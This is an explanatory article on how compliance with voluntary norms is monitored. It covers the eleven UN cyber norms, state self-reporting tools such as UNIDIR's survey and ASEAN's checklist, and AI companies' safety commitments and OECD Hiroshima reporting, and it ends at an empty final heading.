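# Monitoring whether states and companies carry out voluntary norms and commitments

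## What voluntary norms are and what monitoring them involves

A voluntary norm is a shared expectation of conduct that states or companies accept politically but that creates no legal duty. Monitoring such a norm means regularly collecting and publishing information about how far those who accepted it carry it out. Prominent examples are the eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace that a United Nations (UN) expert group set out in 2015 and the safety commitments that artificial intelligence (AI) companies have made to governments since 2023. No court can order a state or company to keep such a promise solely because it made one, so anyone who wants to know whether the promise is being kept has to look for evidence.

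The UN cyber norms appear in the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 states adopted by consensus. Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the General Assembly then welcomed the report without a vote and called on all member states to be guided by it. The experts wrote that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States", but they did not appoint anyone to carry out that assessment.

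### Commitment, monitoring, verification and enforcement

A norm is a shared expectation about behavior, while a commitment is a public promise by a named state or company to do something or refrain from it. For example, many people in the field expect AI developers to guard their models' weights against theft, which is a norm. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In July 2023, seven companies made a commitment to the White House to protect unreleased weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on which staff have access.

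Monitoring that commitment could mean publishing an annual report that lists which protections each company has in place. This would count as monitoring even if the report relied only on what the companies said about themselves. Verification requires checking a claim against evidence that the party making it does not control, for example by having an outside tester try to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account. Enforcement means penalizing a party that fails to do what it promised, for example with a fine or the loss of a contract.

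A scheme can have some of these without the others. For example, an auditor may verify a company's claim but report only to its directors, so the public learns nothing, while a public yearly report may rest on claims that nobody has checked.

Voluntary promises to governments usually have no enforcement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that without penalties a company may stay out, claim to take part while changing nothing, or carry out half of what it promised in a way that outsiders cannot check. The promise may then give the impression that the company has acted when it has not. They also list advantages, including that companies can try different methods of meeting the same goal and can follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

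Conduct that breaches a voluntary norm may also be unlawful. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) states that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other". The norm against damaging critical infrastructure, for example, covers only activity that already breaches a state's international obligations. Governments can also make a voluntary norm binding in domestic law. In *A UN Effect?*, a study for the think tank interface, Pawlak (2026) found that the European Union (EU) carries out the cyber norms most robustly where its legislation defines duties and gives an authority the means to enforce them.

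States disagree about whether voluntary norms are worth having. Kastelic traces the argument through the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN body in which all member states discussed cyber security between 2021 and 2025. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua held that norms without legal force cannot keep the peace, and Russia added that such norms favour states with stronger cyber capabilities. Iran and Cuba doubted the norms' legitimacy because so few states had taken part in writing them. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the problem is poor compliance with existing norms, which a new treaty would not fix. Both sides make claims about how states behave under the norms, and those claims cannot be tested without a record of that behaviour.

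### The monitoring chain

In every monitoring scheme, someone has to turn the promise into indicators, gather evidence on each one, judge the evidence and publish the judgement. Some consequence then has to follow.

An indicator is a specific question, answerable from evidence, that stands for part of a broader promise. The seventh of the eight White House commitments of 2023 concerns research on the risks that AI poses to society. Its text commits companies to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and working to manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned this into four yes-or-no questions:

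- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

The general duty to manage risks proactively has no question of its own, presumably because it is too broad for a yes-or-no answer. Across all eight commitments, the same procedure produced 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. Binary scoring loses some meaning, since a company that runs one small privacy project could earn the same "yes" as one that rebuilds its products around privacy. Wang and colleagues accept that the scale is potentially reductive, but they chose it because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion.

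The difficulty of this step depends largely on how the original promise was worded. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 text was often vague, and they recommend that future commitments state the specific goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. They also found that some duties applied to the wrong companies. For example, the commitment on model weights applied equally to signatories that largely do not develop models.

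The next step is to gather evidence, and the source of that evidence limits what a monitor can conclude. If the monitor has only what a company has published, a poor result may reflect bad practice or just a lack of disclosure. A company can have good reason not to disclose everything, since a full description of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. For the cyber norms, United Nations experts in 2021 encouraged states to survey their own national efforts and share their experiences, which makes each state the main source of evidence about its own conduct.

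Someone then has to judge whether the party has kept its commitment. This may be the party itself, its peers in the scheme, a paid auditor or an uninvited outsider, and each will have different access and different reasons to be lenient. The 2015 experts had "the international community" in mind as the assessor, but that term doesn't identify any particular person or body.

Monitors can judge whether a commitment has been kept without publishing their findings. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between six AI companies and the US president, each company's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Such a report can lead to improvements inside the company, but it informs outsiders only if someone releases it.

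A published judgement need not lead to punishment. Other parties may criticise the party that fell short, revise the promise, replace it with a law, or offer help. The United Nations experts of 2015 expected that developing countries in particular might be unable to carry out the norms until they had acquired the capacity. For such a country, a finding of poor implementation is most useful as a way to request assistance.

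If any step fails, the later steps cannot be done. The UN process has had trouble with the first step. Its chair drafted a checklist of practical actions for carrying out the norms, but the OEWG's final report of 2025 only took note of it.

### The eleven UN cyber norms

The norms are lettered a to k, after the sub-paragraphs of the 2015 report. The plain versions below shorten the official text. They follow Pawlak's classification, in which positive norms are those for taking an action and prohibitive norms are those for showing restraint.

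| Norm | What it asks of a state | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate with other states to make digital technology more secure and to prevent harmful practices | Positive |
| b | After an incident, weigh all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of finding the culprit | Positive |
| c | Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means | Prohibitive |
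| d | Consider how best to cooperate against criminal and terrorist uses of digital technology | Positive |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression | Positive |
| f | Do not intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Prohibitive |
| g | Protect your own critical infrastructure | Positive |
| h | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Positive |
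| i | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools | Positive |
| j | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the remedies | Positive |
| k | Do not harm another state's cyber emergency response teams, and do not use your own for attacks | Prohibitive |

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, hospitals, water supply and banking, though each state decides which sectors qualify. Emergency response teams are technical units that handle cyber incidents for a country or organisation.

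The two labels reflect each norm's main demand, but several norms contain both kinds. Norm c is worded as a prohibition, but the United Nations experts of 2021 read it as also calling for action. Under their reading, a state that learns of wrongful activity on its territory should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. They did not expect states to monitor all traffic crossing their networks. Norm e counts as positive, but respecting privacy also means refraining from unlawful mass surveillance, which the same experts singled out as especially damaging. An assessor who looks only for new privacy laws under norm e would miss this part of the norm.

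### Why restraint is harder to document than action

Pawlak observes that steps taken under positive norms are generally easier to identify than compliance with prohibitive ones. A state that protects its power grid leaves evidence when it passes a law, funds an agency and runs exercises, whereas refraining from an attack on a neighbour's grid leaves no such evidence. If no attack is observed, the state may be respecting norm f, but it may also lack the skill or a current motive to attack, or it may have attacked without anyone noticing.

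Evidence of a breach is also hard to get. Attribution, the finding that a particular state or group carried out a cyber operation, is slow and open to dispute because attackers can route their work through computers in other countries. The 2021 experts cautioned that an incident coming from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible. The wording of the norms also makes breaches harder to prove. Norms c, f and k all use the word "knowingly". Norm f applies to intentional damage that is contrary to international law, so an accuser has to establish a purpose and a legal conclusion as well as the technical facts.

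Monitors therefore tend to look at the policies and procedures meant to ensure restraint. For norm f, the 2021 experts encouraged states to adopt policies and laws requiring comprehensive review and oversight of any operation that may affect another country's critical infrastructure. An outsider can confirm that such a review procedure exists, but it is harder to confirm that officials followed it before a secret operation.

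The EU's record on norm k, which bars states from attacking each other's emergency response teams, shows that the available evidence can reveal little about whether states comply. Pawlak lists three activities that support the norm: defining in law what the teams do, having them cooperate in networks, and publishing a list of recognised teams so that others know which ones are off limits. The EU does all three, but it has no EU-wide rule against attacking foreign teams because national security remains a matter for its member states. A member state could take part in all three activities and still break into another country's response team.

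A single well-attributed operation may be enough to show that a state broke a prohibitive norm, but even many years without a detected violation cannot prove that it complied. Evidence of compliance with a positive norm accumulates more easily, though a government may do less in practice than its laws require.

Company promises divide in the same way. Most of the 2023 White House commitments are promises to take actions, such as testing models and publishing reports on their limitations. The 2026 Accord adds an expectation that models will not break into technical systems in unintended ways. A company can show that it kept that promise only if somebody has looked thoroughly for intrusions.

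### The main AI commitments since 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of generative AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 text covers models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, while the September text covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced. The September text could therefore cover a weaker developer's new model that the July text would not. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded. Wang and colleagues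 found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, under its Hiroshima Process. The governments wrote the code and invited organisations to follow it, so it had no company signatories at launch. It also came without a monitor, although in 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a voluntary scheme in which participants describe their own practices.

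At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several regions made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the host governments, the United Kingdom and South Korea. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies promised to publish their own frameworks for handling severe risks, but the commitments named no outside body to check compliance.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which created no new regulatory requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Under the accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, and no common monitor covers all six. Government officials also follow its progress. They met the companies on 3 December to discuss implementation and set dates for some of the controls, according to CNA's *US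 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Four questions to ask of the evidence

Evidence about whether states and companies keep voluntary promises ranges from government questionnaires to leaked logs. These kinds of evidence can be compared by asking who produces them, who can check them, what they measure, and what they miss.

Who produces the information matters because a party that describes its own conduct has an interest in the result, and a competitor or a paid auditor may have one too. Checking the information depends on access. Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but only someone who can see its internal records can confirm that staff followed it on a given day.

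Evidence of whether a state or company follows a norm can cover its documents, activity or conduct. For norm h, on requests for help, a state's documents may include a written procedure for such requests and a named contact point. Its activity may include taking part in exercises and acknowledging the requests that arrive. Its conduct is what it does when a country it dislikes asks for help against hackers it finds useful. For an AI company, the document would be a published safety framework, the activity would be the tests it runs, and the conduct would be its decision on whether to go ahead with a profitable release after a test has gone badly.

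Every source also has gaps. Self-reports leave out what their authors prefer not to mention, and outside scores based on public documents miss good practice that companies keep confidential. Incident records cover only breaches that someone detected and was willing to disclose.

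## What states report about themselves on the UN cyber norms

UN bodies, regional organisations and researchers have written guidance, questionnaires and checklists to help governments describe how they carry out the cyber norms, but none of these gives outsiders the right to inspect anything. The value of a self-report therefore depends on how specific the questions are and whether a reader can confirm the answers from another source.

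### The guidance of 2021

Each of the eleven norms is only a sentence or two long. A 2021 report by UN experts added several paragraphs to each one on what a state could do to carry it out. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reprints the norms and this guidance in its questionnaire for governments, the *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations Recommendations on Responsible Use* (2022).

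Some of the guidance is precise enough to turn into indicators. Under norm c, on the misuse of a state's territory, the experts say that the affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes. The notified state should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act took place. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting its claims. A monitor could ask both governments whether the affected state sent a notice and the other state answered it.

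The guidance on norm j concerns coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. The experts suggested that states adopt disclosure policies, curb the commercial trade in flaws and consider legal protection for researchers who look for them. On norm k, they suggested that states publicly declare that they will not use their emergency response teams for malicious activity abroad. They also suggested rules separating the teams' work from other government functions.

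The experts phrased most of this guidance as what states "could" do or "could consider". They set no minimum requirements or deadlines, so assessors have no agreed standard for judging that a state has failed. The experts also encouraged national self-surveys, for which the UN offers UNIDIR's questionnaire.

### The UNIDIR survey

In April 2020, several states proposed that the UN Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) attach a model questionnaire to its report. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade published the proposal as *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations General Assembly Resolution 70/237* (2020). In 2021 the OEWG recommended that states use the survey voluntarily. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and Australia launched the online version on 30 March 2022.

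The form has four parts, covering international law, the norms, confidence-building measures (steps such as exchanging contact details to reduce the risk of misunderstanding) and capacity-building (help with skills, staff and institutions). For each norm, a government answers "yes", "under consideration" or "no" to whether it has taken actions consistent with it. If it answers "yes" or "under consideration", it lists its initiatives and gives each one's status, a description of up to 200 words, any lessons learned and links to public documents. A "no" leads to a list of obstacles, including a lack of political priority, unclear responsibilities and shortages of staff, knowledge or money.

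States may skip any question in the questionnaire. Its last part covers any assistance they have requested, received or given. UNIDIR invites states to repeat the questionnaire at least every 12 to 24 months so that they can compare their answers over time.

By default, nobody outside a government sees the answers its officials type into UNIDIR's web form, and UNIDIR does not automatically save them. A government that wants to publish its answers has to email the finished document to UNIDIR. UNIDIR then confirms with that country's UN mission or another national authority that the sender is legitimate, but nobody checks whether the answers are true. UNIDIR does not edit the text, and the government can have it taken down at any time.

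Pawlak reports that Czechia is the only one of the UN's 193 member states to have made its survey answers public. How many governments have completed the survey privately is unknown, because UNIDIR keeps no copies unless governments send them. Some may have found it useful for coordinating their ministries, which UNIDIR gives as one of the survey's purposes.

Wider publication would not solve a problem with the norms that prohibit conduct. The opening question is the same for all eleven norms, including norm f on damaging critical infrastructure and norm k on attacking response teams. A government that had secretly disrupted a foreign power grid, but had also adopted a policy requiring legal review of such operations, could truthfully answer that it had taken actions consistent with norm f. The form has no question about actions contrary to the norm. If it did, few governments would probably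 admit to any, but a false denial would be on record if evidence of the operation came out later.

### National papers and regional accounts

Some governments have published their own accounts of how they carry out the norms. Pawlak lists papers from the United Kingdom and Canada in 2019, Australia and South Korea in 2020, and Russia in 2021. These papers link domestic measures to particular norms, so they are more informative than a general statement of support. Twelve European governments also published a joint paper in 2024 on good practice under norm c. No EU member state has yet published a comprehensive account covering all eleven norms.

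These papers are hard to compare because each government chose its own format and contents. Russia's paper uses a different catalogue of norms. Its title describes it as a review of whether national legislation complies, and such a review can reveal little about what a state's intelligence services do abroad. The five national papers all date from 2021 or earlier, so they can't show whether those governments kept up the measures they described.

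Regional organisations have recently done more of this work. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist in February 2025. The African Union was developing implementation guidelines in 2026, according to Pawlak, and the EU prepared an account of its own implementation for the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026. A regional account can save small governments some drafting, but it can also hide differences between members, because a statement that a region has adopted a practice may not be true of every country in it.

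### The ASEAN checklist

In 2018, ASEAN's ministers responsible for cybersecurity subscribed in principle to the eleven norms. ASEAN offers all states, including small ones with limited capacity, a checklist meant to turn those norms into practical steps. UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs helped produce it.

Each norm has a table of steps divided into five fields, policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy. ASEAN suggests which agencies should review each field, such as the foreign ministry for diplomacy and the justice ministry and police for law. Another column lists training and other activities that could help a government carry out the steps. The tables have no scoring system or column for recording progress, and ASEAN tells states they need not take every step.

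Many steps recur across norms. Setting up or appointing a national emergency response team appears under at least six norms (a, b, c, i, j and k), as does legal training for officials. This repetition makes sense in a planning document, because a country without a response team will struggle with most of the norms. But it would distort a score, because anyone adding up the completed steps would count the same team six times.

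### The Chair's draft checklist

The UN came close to adopting a checklist of its own. Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired the 2021–2025 OEWG through eleven substantive sessions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). His draft, the Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, listed steps for each norm. The OEWG's 2024 report included a version in an annex, and ASEAN repeatedly cites that report as a source for its own steps.

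The borrowed steps, which give a good idea of what the draft contained, include classing response teams as critical infrastructure, protecting researchers who report flaws, and having a notified state acknowledge a complaint about activity on its territory. All three had appeared in some form in the 2021 guidance, which the UN experts adopted by consensus. The steps were therefore mostly familiar, and adopting the draft would mainly have given them a new status as a common UN list.

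In 2025 the Chair attached the checklist to the first draft of the OEWG's final report as Annex I. *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, published by the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes the positions states took in the closing negotiations. The checklist had broad support. Western states and their partners wanted to focus on carrying out existing norms and leave decisions on new ones to the permanent body that would follow. Several developing countries agreed with that emphasis but pointed to their limited capacity. Another group of countries wanted work on new norms to continue.

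Iran was among the states that resisted the focus on implementation. Pawlak reports that Russia, Iran and Cuba considered implementation "overemphasized" and wanted states to keep developing new rules, including legally binding ones, as technology changes. A standard UN checklist of actions for the eleven norms could weaken the case for new rules, even if every step on it is harmless, because a government can more easily argue that the remaining task is to complete the list and that a treaty can wait. This may explain why a voluntary checklist met such determined resistance.

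States adopted the final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The checklist was no longer attached. Annex I instead contains arrangements for the Global Mechanism, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. States kept the checklist as a subject for further discussion. Digital Watch found that they also softened the language on additional norms, so neither side got what it wanted. Many delegations, according to Digital Watch, regretted losing the checklist annex, which they saw as an important practical tool.

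### Old norms or new ones

In a sentence meant to settle the wider dispute, the final report described developing further norms and implementing existing ones as "not mutually exclusive", the same wording the OEWG had used in its 2021 report. After four more years of meetings, the two sides still had the compromise they started with, and they took their disagreement into the new body.

The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles and meets for two weeks a year, according to the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital (2026). One week is a plenary session, and the other is for two thematic groups, one on specific threats to international security and one on capacity-building. States mandated the Mechanism to discuss the existing norms and how to implement them, while recognising that further norms could be developed over time.

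At the organisational session in March 2026, the EU named the checklist as an area for further improvement. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that China was the only delegation to stress that developing the framework further matters as much as implementing it. Iran and Russia asked for changes to the draft agenda so that it would match the agreed mandate exactly, while other delegations backed the Chair's version. Digital Watch's summary of the discussion, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, ends without an agreed agenda. Pawlak links that failure to the same dispute over old and new norms.

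The Global Mechanism held its first plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, reports that Russia's delegation particularly emphasized legally binding agreements. In the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, one delegation recalls suggesting in March that the first thematic group could discuss the checklist in more depth. Supporters of the checklist were thus still trying to get time to discuss it a year after the OEWG ended. UNODA scheduled the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

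Pawlak writes that documenting implementation is particularly important for the camp opposed to Russia's view, because it helps counter the claim that the current framework lacks practical relevance. Governments in that camp therefore have a reason to publish success stories, while supporters of a treaty have a reason to report failures, at least those of other countries.

### The interface study of the EU

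Pawlak's July 2026 study of the EU is the most detailed public account of putting the norms into practice. It is an outside study, but it draws largely on official EU documents and follows a method that a government could use for its own report.

For each norm, Pawlak drew up questions, partly adapted from the OEWG Chair's draft checklist. Pawlak then identified activities that support the norm's aims and looked for corresponding EU legislation, policies, institutions and partnerships. The study included laws in force and published policies, but not proposals still under discussion or the national laws and activities of the 27 member states.

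The study counted a measure if its substance matched the aims of a norm, even if nobody had the UN in mind when adopting it. This is a sensible way to find out what exists, since few officials who write rules for electricity companies mention the UN norms, and Pawlak found that the EU's implementation is largely implicit. But it also means that the study can't show how much the norms influenced European policy. Some of the measures it counts are older than the norms. For example, it counts the cybercrime centre that Europol, the EU's police agency, opened in 2013 as part of how the EU carries out norm d, which dates from 2015.

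Pawlak offers two possible explanations for this. The norms may have had little effect, with the EU acting for its own reasons, or governments may have absorbed the norms so thoroughly that they no longer need to mention them. The study's evidence is compatible with both, although the second cannot apply to measures that predate the norms. Pawlak explains those measures more convincingly as "alignment", in which states that help write international norms model those norms on their existing domestic practice.

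The study identified 55 activities within the EU and gave examples of EU projects that help other countries in eight areas, such as incident response and criminal justice. Pawlak concludes that the EU has put positive norms into practice more readily than prohibitive ones, and the lists for each norm fit this conclusion. Norm i, on supply chain security, has nine activities and norm j, on vulnerability reporting, has seven, while norm f, on not damaging critical infrastructure, has four and norm k has three. Some activities count towards more than one norm.

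The measures also differ in kind. Under norm j, EU law requires every member state to name a response team that acts as an intermediary between people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. The team must follow up diligently and protect the finder's anonymity. Under norm f, the activities include agreeing a common reading of international law, which could restrain a military planner who takes it seriously, but also establishing a cyber command and holding regular meetings of military cyber commanders. A cyber command could carry out an attack on infrastructure, so its existence is weak evidence of restraint unless it comes with rules on what it may target.

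Because national security remains with the member states, a study of EU institutions would find little under norms f and k whether all 27 members complied fully or some were breaking into foreign networks. The result reflects where the EU has powers and is not evidence that European states comply less with the prohibitions.

Pawlak also sees convergence between regions, because the EU's practice, the ASEAN checklist, the Chair's draft and UNIDIR's research contain many of the same building blocks. Part of this overlap probably exists because ASEAN drew on the Chair's draft and UNIDIR's research, and Pawlak's questions come partly from the Chair's draft. The overlap still suggests that cyber officials in several regions accept the same basic list of institutions, but it's weaker evidence that states reached the same practices independently.

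### What a full set of ticks would prove

The same kind of checklist works differently for norm j, which calls for action, than for norm k, which calls for restraint. ASEAN's table has 27 numbered steps for norm j and 19 for norm k.

Together, the steps under norm j would let a student who finds a flaw in a ministry's website check the government's disclosure rules to see what testing is allowed, then report the flaw to the national response team through its public contact point. A dedicated office, with a procedure for urgent cases that affect critical infrastructure, would pass the report to the company that made the software. The response team would then publish advisories so that other users could protect themselves.

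Outsiders can check much of this without special access, because the rules and advisories are public and researchers who have reported flaws can say how long they waited for a reply. If a state honestly ticked every item, that would therefore be good evidence that it encourages responsible reporting, which is the main commitment in norm j.

Some gaps remain even here. ASEAN asks governments only to consider whether legislation in support of responsible reporting is feasible, so officials could study the idea, reject it and still record the step as completed. The student might then face prosecution for looking at the website. No step deals specifically with flaws that a state's own intelligence services discover and may prefer to keep for their operations. The 2021 experts had touched on this when they suggested impartial frameworks to guide how governments handle vulnerabilities.

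Under norm k, a state should not harm another state's response teams or use its own teams for malicious activity. Most of the 19 steps help a government set up a response team, define its role, train its staff and protect its systems. These steps are useful, but they mainly strengthen the state's own team and do not directly concern either part of the norm.

A few steps do address the second demand. The government can adopt a code of conduct, which could remind team members not to take part in offensive operations, and state publicly that it will not use the team maliciously. A clear mandate also helps, because a team whose legal duties are limited to defence has less room to do anything else.

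No step in the checklist addresses how a state treats other countries' response teams. An attack on a foreign team would most likely come from an intelligence agency or a military unit, and the code of conduct would not apply to either. The closest step is a suggestion that a government use its public statement to ask other states not to attack its own team. Completing every step would therefore show that a state has an organised team and has promised not to misuse it, but not whether the state follows the first part of the norm, which concerns other countries' teams.

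| Norm | Step in the ASEAN checklist | What a tick would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | Give the public a contact point for reporting flaws | People who find flaws have somewhere to send them | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
| j | Consider the feasibility of a law that supports responsible reporting | Officials have looked at the question | Whether researchers have legal protection |
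| j | Issue up-to-date advisories | Users can learn about some flaws and remedies | Whether the state is withholding others |
| k | Publish a list of declared response teams | Other states know which teams are off limits | Whether this state respects foreign teams |
| k | Adopt a code of conduct for team members | The team has written rules | What intelligence and military units may do |
| k | State publicly that the team will not act maliciously | The government has made a specific promise | Whether it keeps the promise |

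A better indicator for norm k would cover whether the state's rules for offensive operations prohibit targeting foreign response teams, and who checks proposed targets against the published lists of such teams. A government could disclose that such a rule exists without revealing any operation. Outsiders still couldn't confirm that officials obey it, but they would have evidence about the restraint the norm calls for.

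### Does a checklist reward paperwork?

Critics can object that checklists favour countries with many laws and officials, and the evidence above gives this objection some support. The EU gets credit for institutions it created before the norms existed, and one response team can count towards several norms. A government can complete some steps merely by considering something. A rich state with an aggressive intelligence service could complete far more of the list than a poor one that has never attacked anyone.

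Checklists are usually defended as planning tools, and the documents support this. ASEAN lists suggested training beside the steps and lets each government choose according to its own priorities and capacities. The OEWG recommended the UNIDIR survey in the capacity-building part of its 2021 report, and the UN experts described the survey as a way for states to assess their "own priorities, needs and resources". A government that uses these tools for planning can use an unticked box to show a donor, for example, that it has a disclosure policy but nobody trained to handle the reports.

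This reply works as long as the government is the main reader. An official who exaggerates in a private self-assessment makes it harder for the country to get the help it needs. But when the government publishes the list as proof of good behaviour, gaps become embarrassing, and laws that already exist are the easiest thing to report. Pawlak recommends that the EU present its practice more openly as implementation of the UN norms, partly to answer states that doubt whether existing norms are adequate. That would give outsiders more information, but they are also most likely to mistake a list of laws for evidence of compliance when a government publishes it for this purpose.

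Whether old laws should count depends on what the reader wants to know. A law from 2010 that works is as good as one from 2020 for protecting a country's hospitals from cyberattack, but it is no evidence that the UN norms changed the country's behaviour. Readers could judge both if self-reports gave the date of each measure and the reason for adopting it. UNIDIR's form has a field for the status of each initiative, but none for the date or the reason.

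The paperwork problem is easier to reduce for positive norms. Pawlak advises the EU to track how it implements the norms without using a binary checklist, and to record which institution is responsible for each norm and which law applies. The study also points to reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on how much money and staff go into information security under the EU's main cybersecurity laws. Spending is not the same as security, but tracking it would make it easier to notice a law with no budget.

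ENISA has also compared how EU member states handle vulnerability disclosure. In 2022 it found that Belgium, France, Lithuania and the Netherlands had put policy requirements in place, while the other members were at earlier stages or had no policy. This is the kind of policy a government would tick off under norm j, but ENISA's comparison is more informative than a tick from each government would have been, because it covered all the member states and reported which had not finished.

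## What AI companies report about themselves

Some AI companies describe their own conduct by answering a common questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, and many leading developers also publish safety documents of their own design. Anyone can read these company reports and compare them with other evidence, whereas governments mostly keep their answers to the UN cyber survey private.

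### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's code encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

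Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first reports for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- publishing information about AI systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
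- research on safety and risks to society
- using AI for the benefit of society

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* reproduces the reporting form. One question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, takes a yes-or-no answer. Organisations answer the rest in open text boxes with no set length. They cover, for example, how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, and whether it trains staff in its risk management practices.

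On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form that combines tick-boxes with text. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications on them or put systems into use, and the form marks which questions suit each role. It also has new questions about AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. A company that uses agents can tick controls such as logging their actions or requiring human approval for sensitive steps, or it can tick "not currently implemented".

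### Who has reported

As of 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in 2025, and the OECD (2025) says Google did too. At least 15 of the 25 organisations filed again in 2026, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and SoftBank had not, although more than a year had passed since their previous reports. The list includes no report from Meta, Nvidia or xAI for either year.

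Many participants are far from the frontier of AI development. The 2026 reports include those of the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, so local recruitment probably explains much of the growth in numbers. That growth did little to widen coverage of the companies that build the most capable models, though Cohere, a Canadian developer, filed for the first time.

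At the launch, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report using the new form. Six months later, 20 of them were on the list of organisations that had reported. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but were still missing, while Anthropic had reported although it was not among the 55. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so a late company has not clearly broken its pledge, but the pledges don't reliably predict how many organisations will report.

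### What the OECD checks and what it found

An organisation that submits a report attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full under the organisation's name.

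The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of recognised participants for giving false information or acting contrary to its report. OECD staff do not check the substance of the reports, so an outsider, such as a journalist or former employee, would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's own analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers the first 20 reports, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Larger technology firms described more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Most organisations had some way of telling users they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks, which let software recognise AI-generated content. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed much of their information through contracts,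 which the public cannot read.

These findings reflect what organisations chose to report. The OECD went further in its press release, announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Unverified, voluntary reports cannot establish that. They are better evidence of which practices companies consider worth claiming. The low reported uptake of watermarking is more believable than the reported successes because companies had little reason to understate their progress.

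Several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. A company can get this benefit even if no outsider reads its report.

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. This is a reasonable concern in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness could score below one that leaves it out. But Bogen and colleagues point out that reporting strong practices does little for a company's reputation if readers cannot tell them from those of its peers.

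### The Seoul deadline

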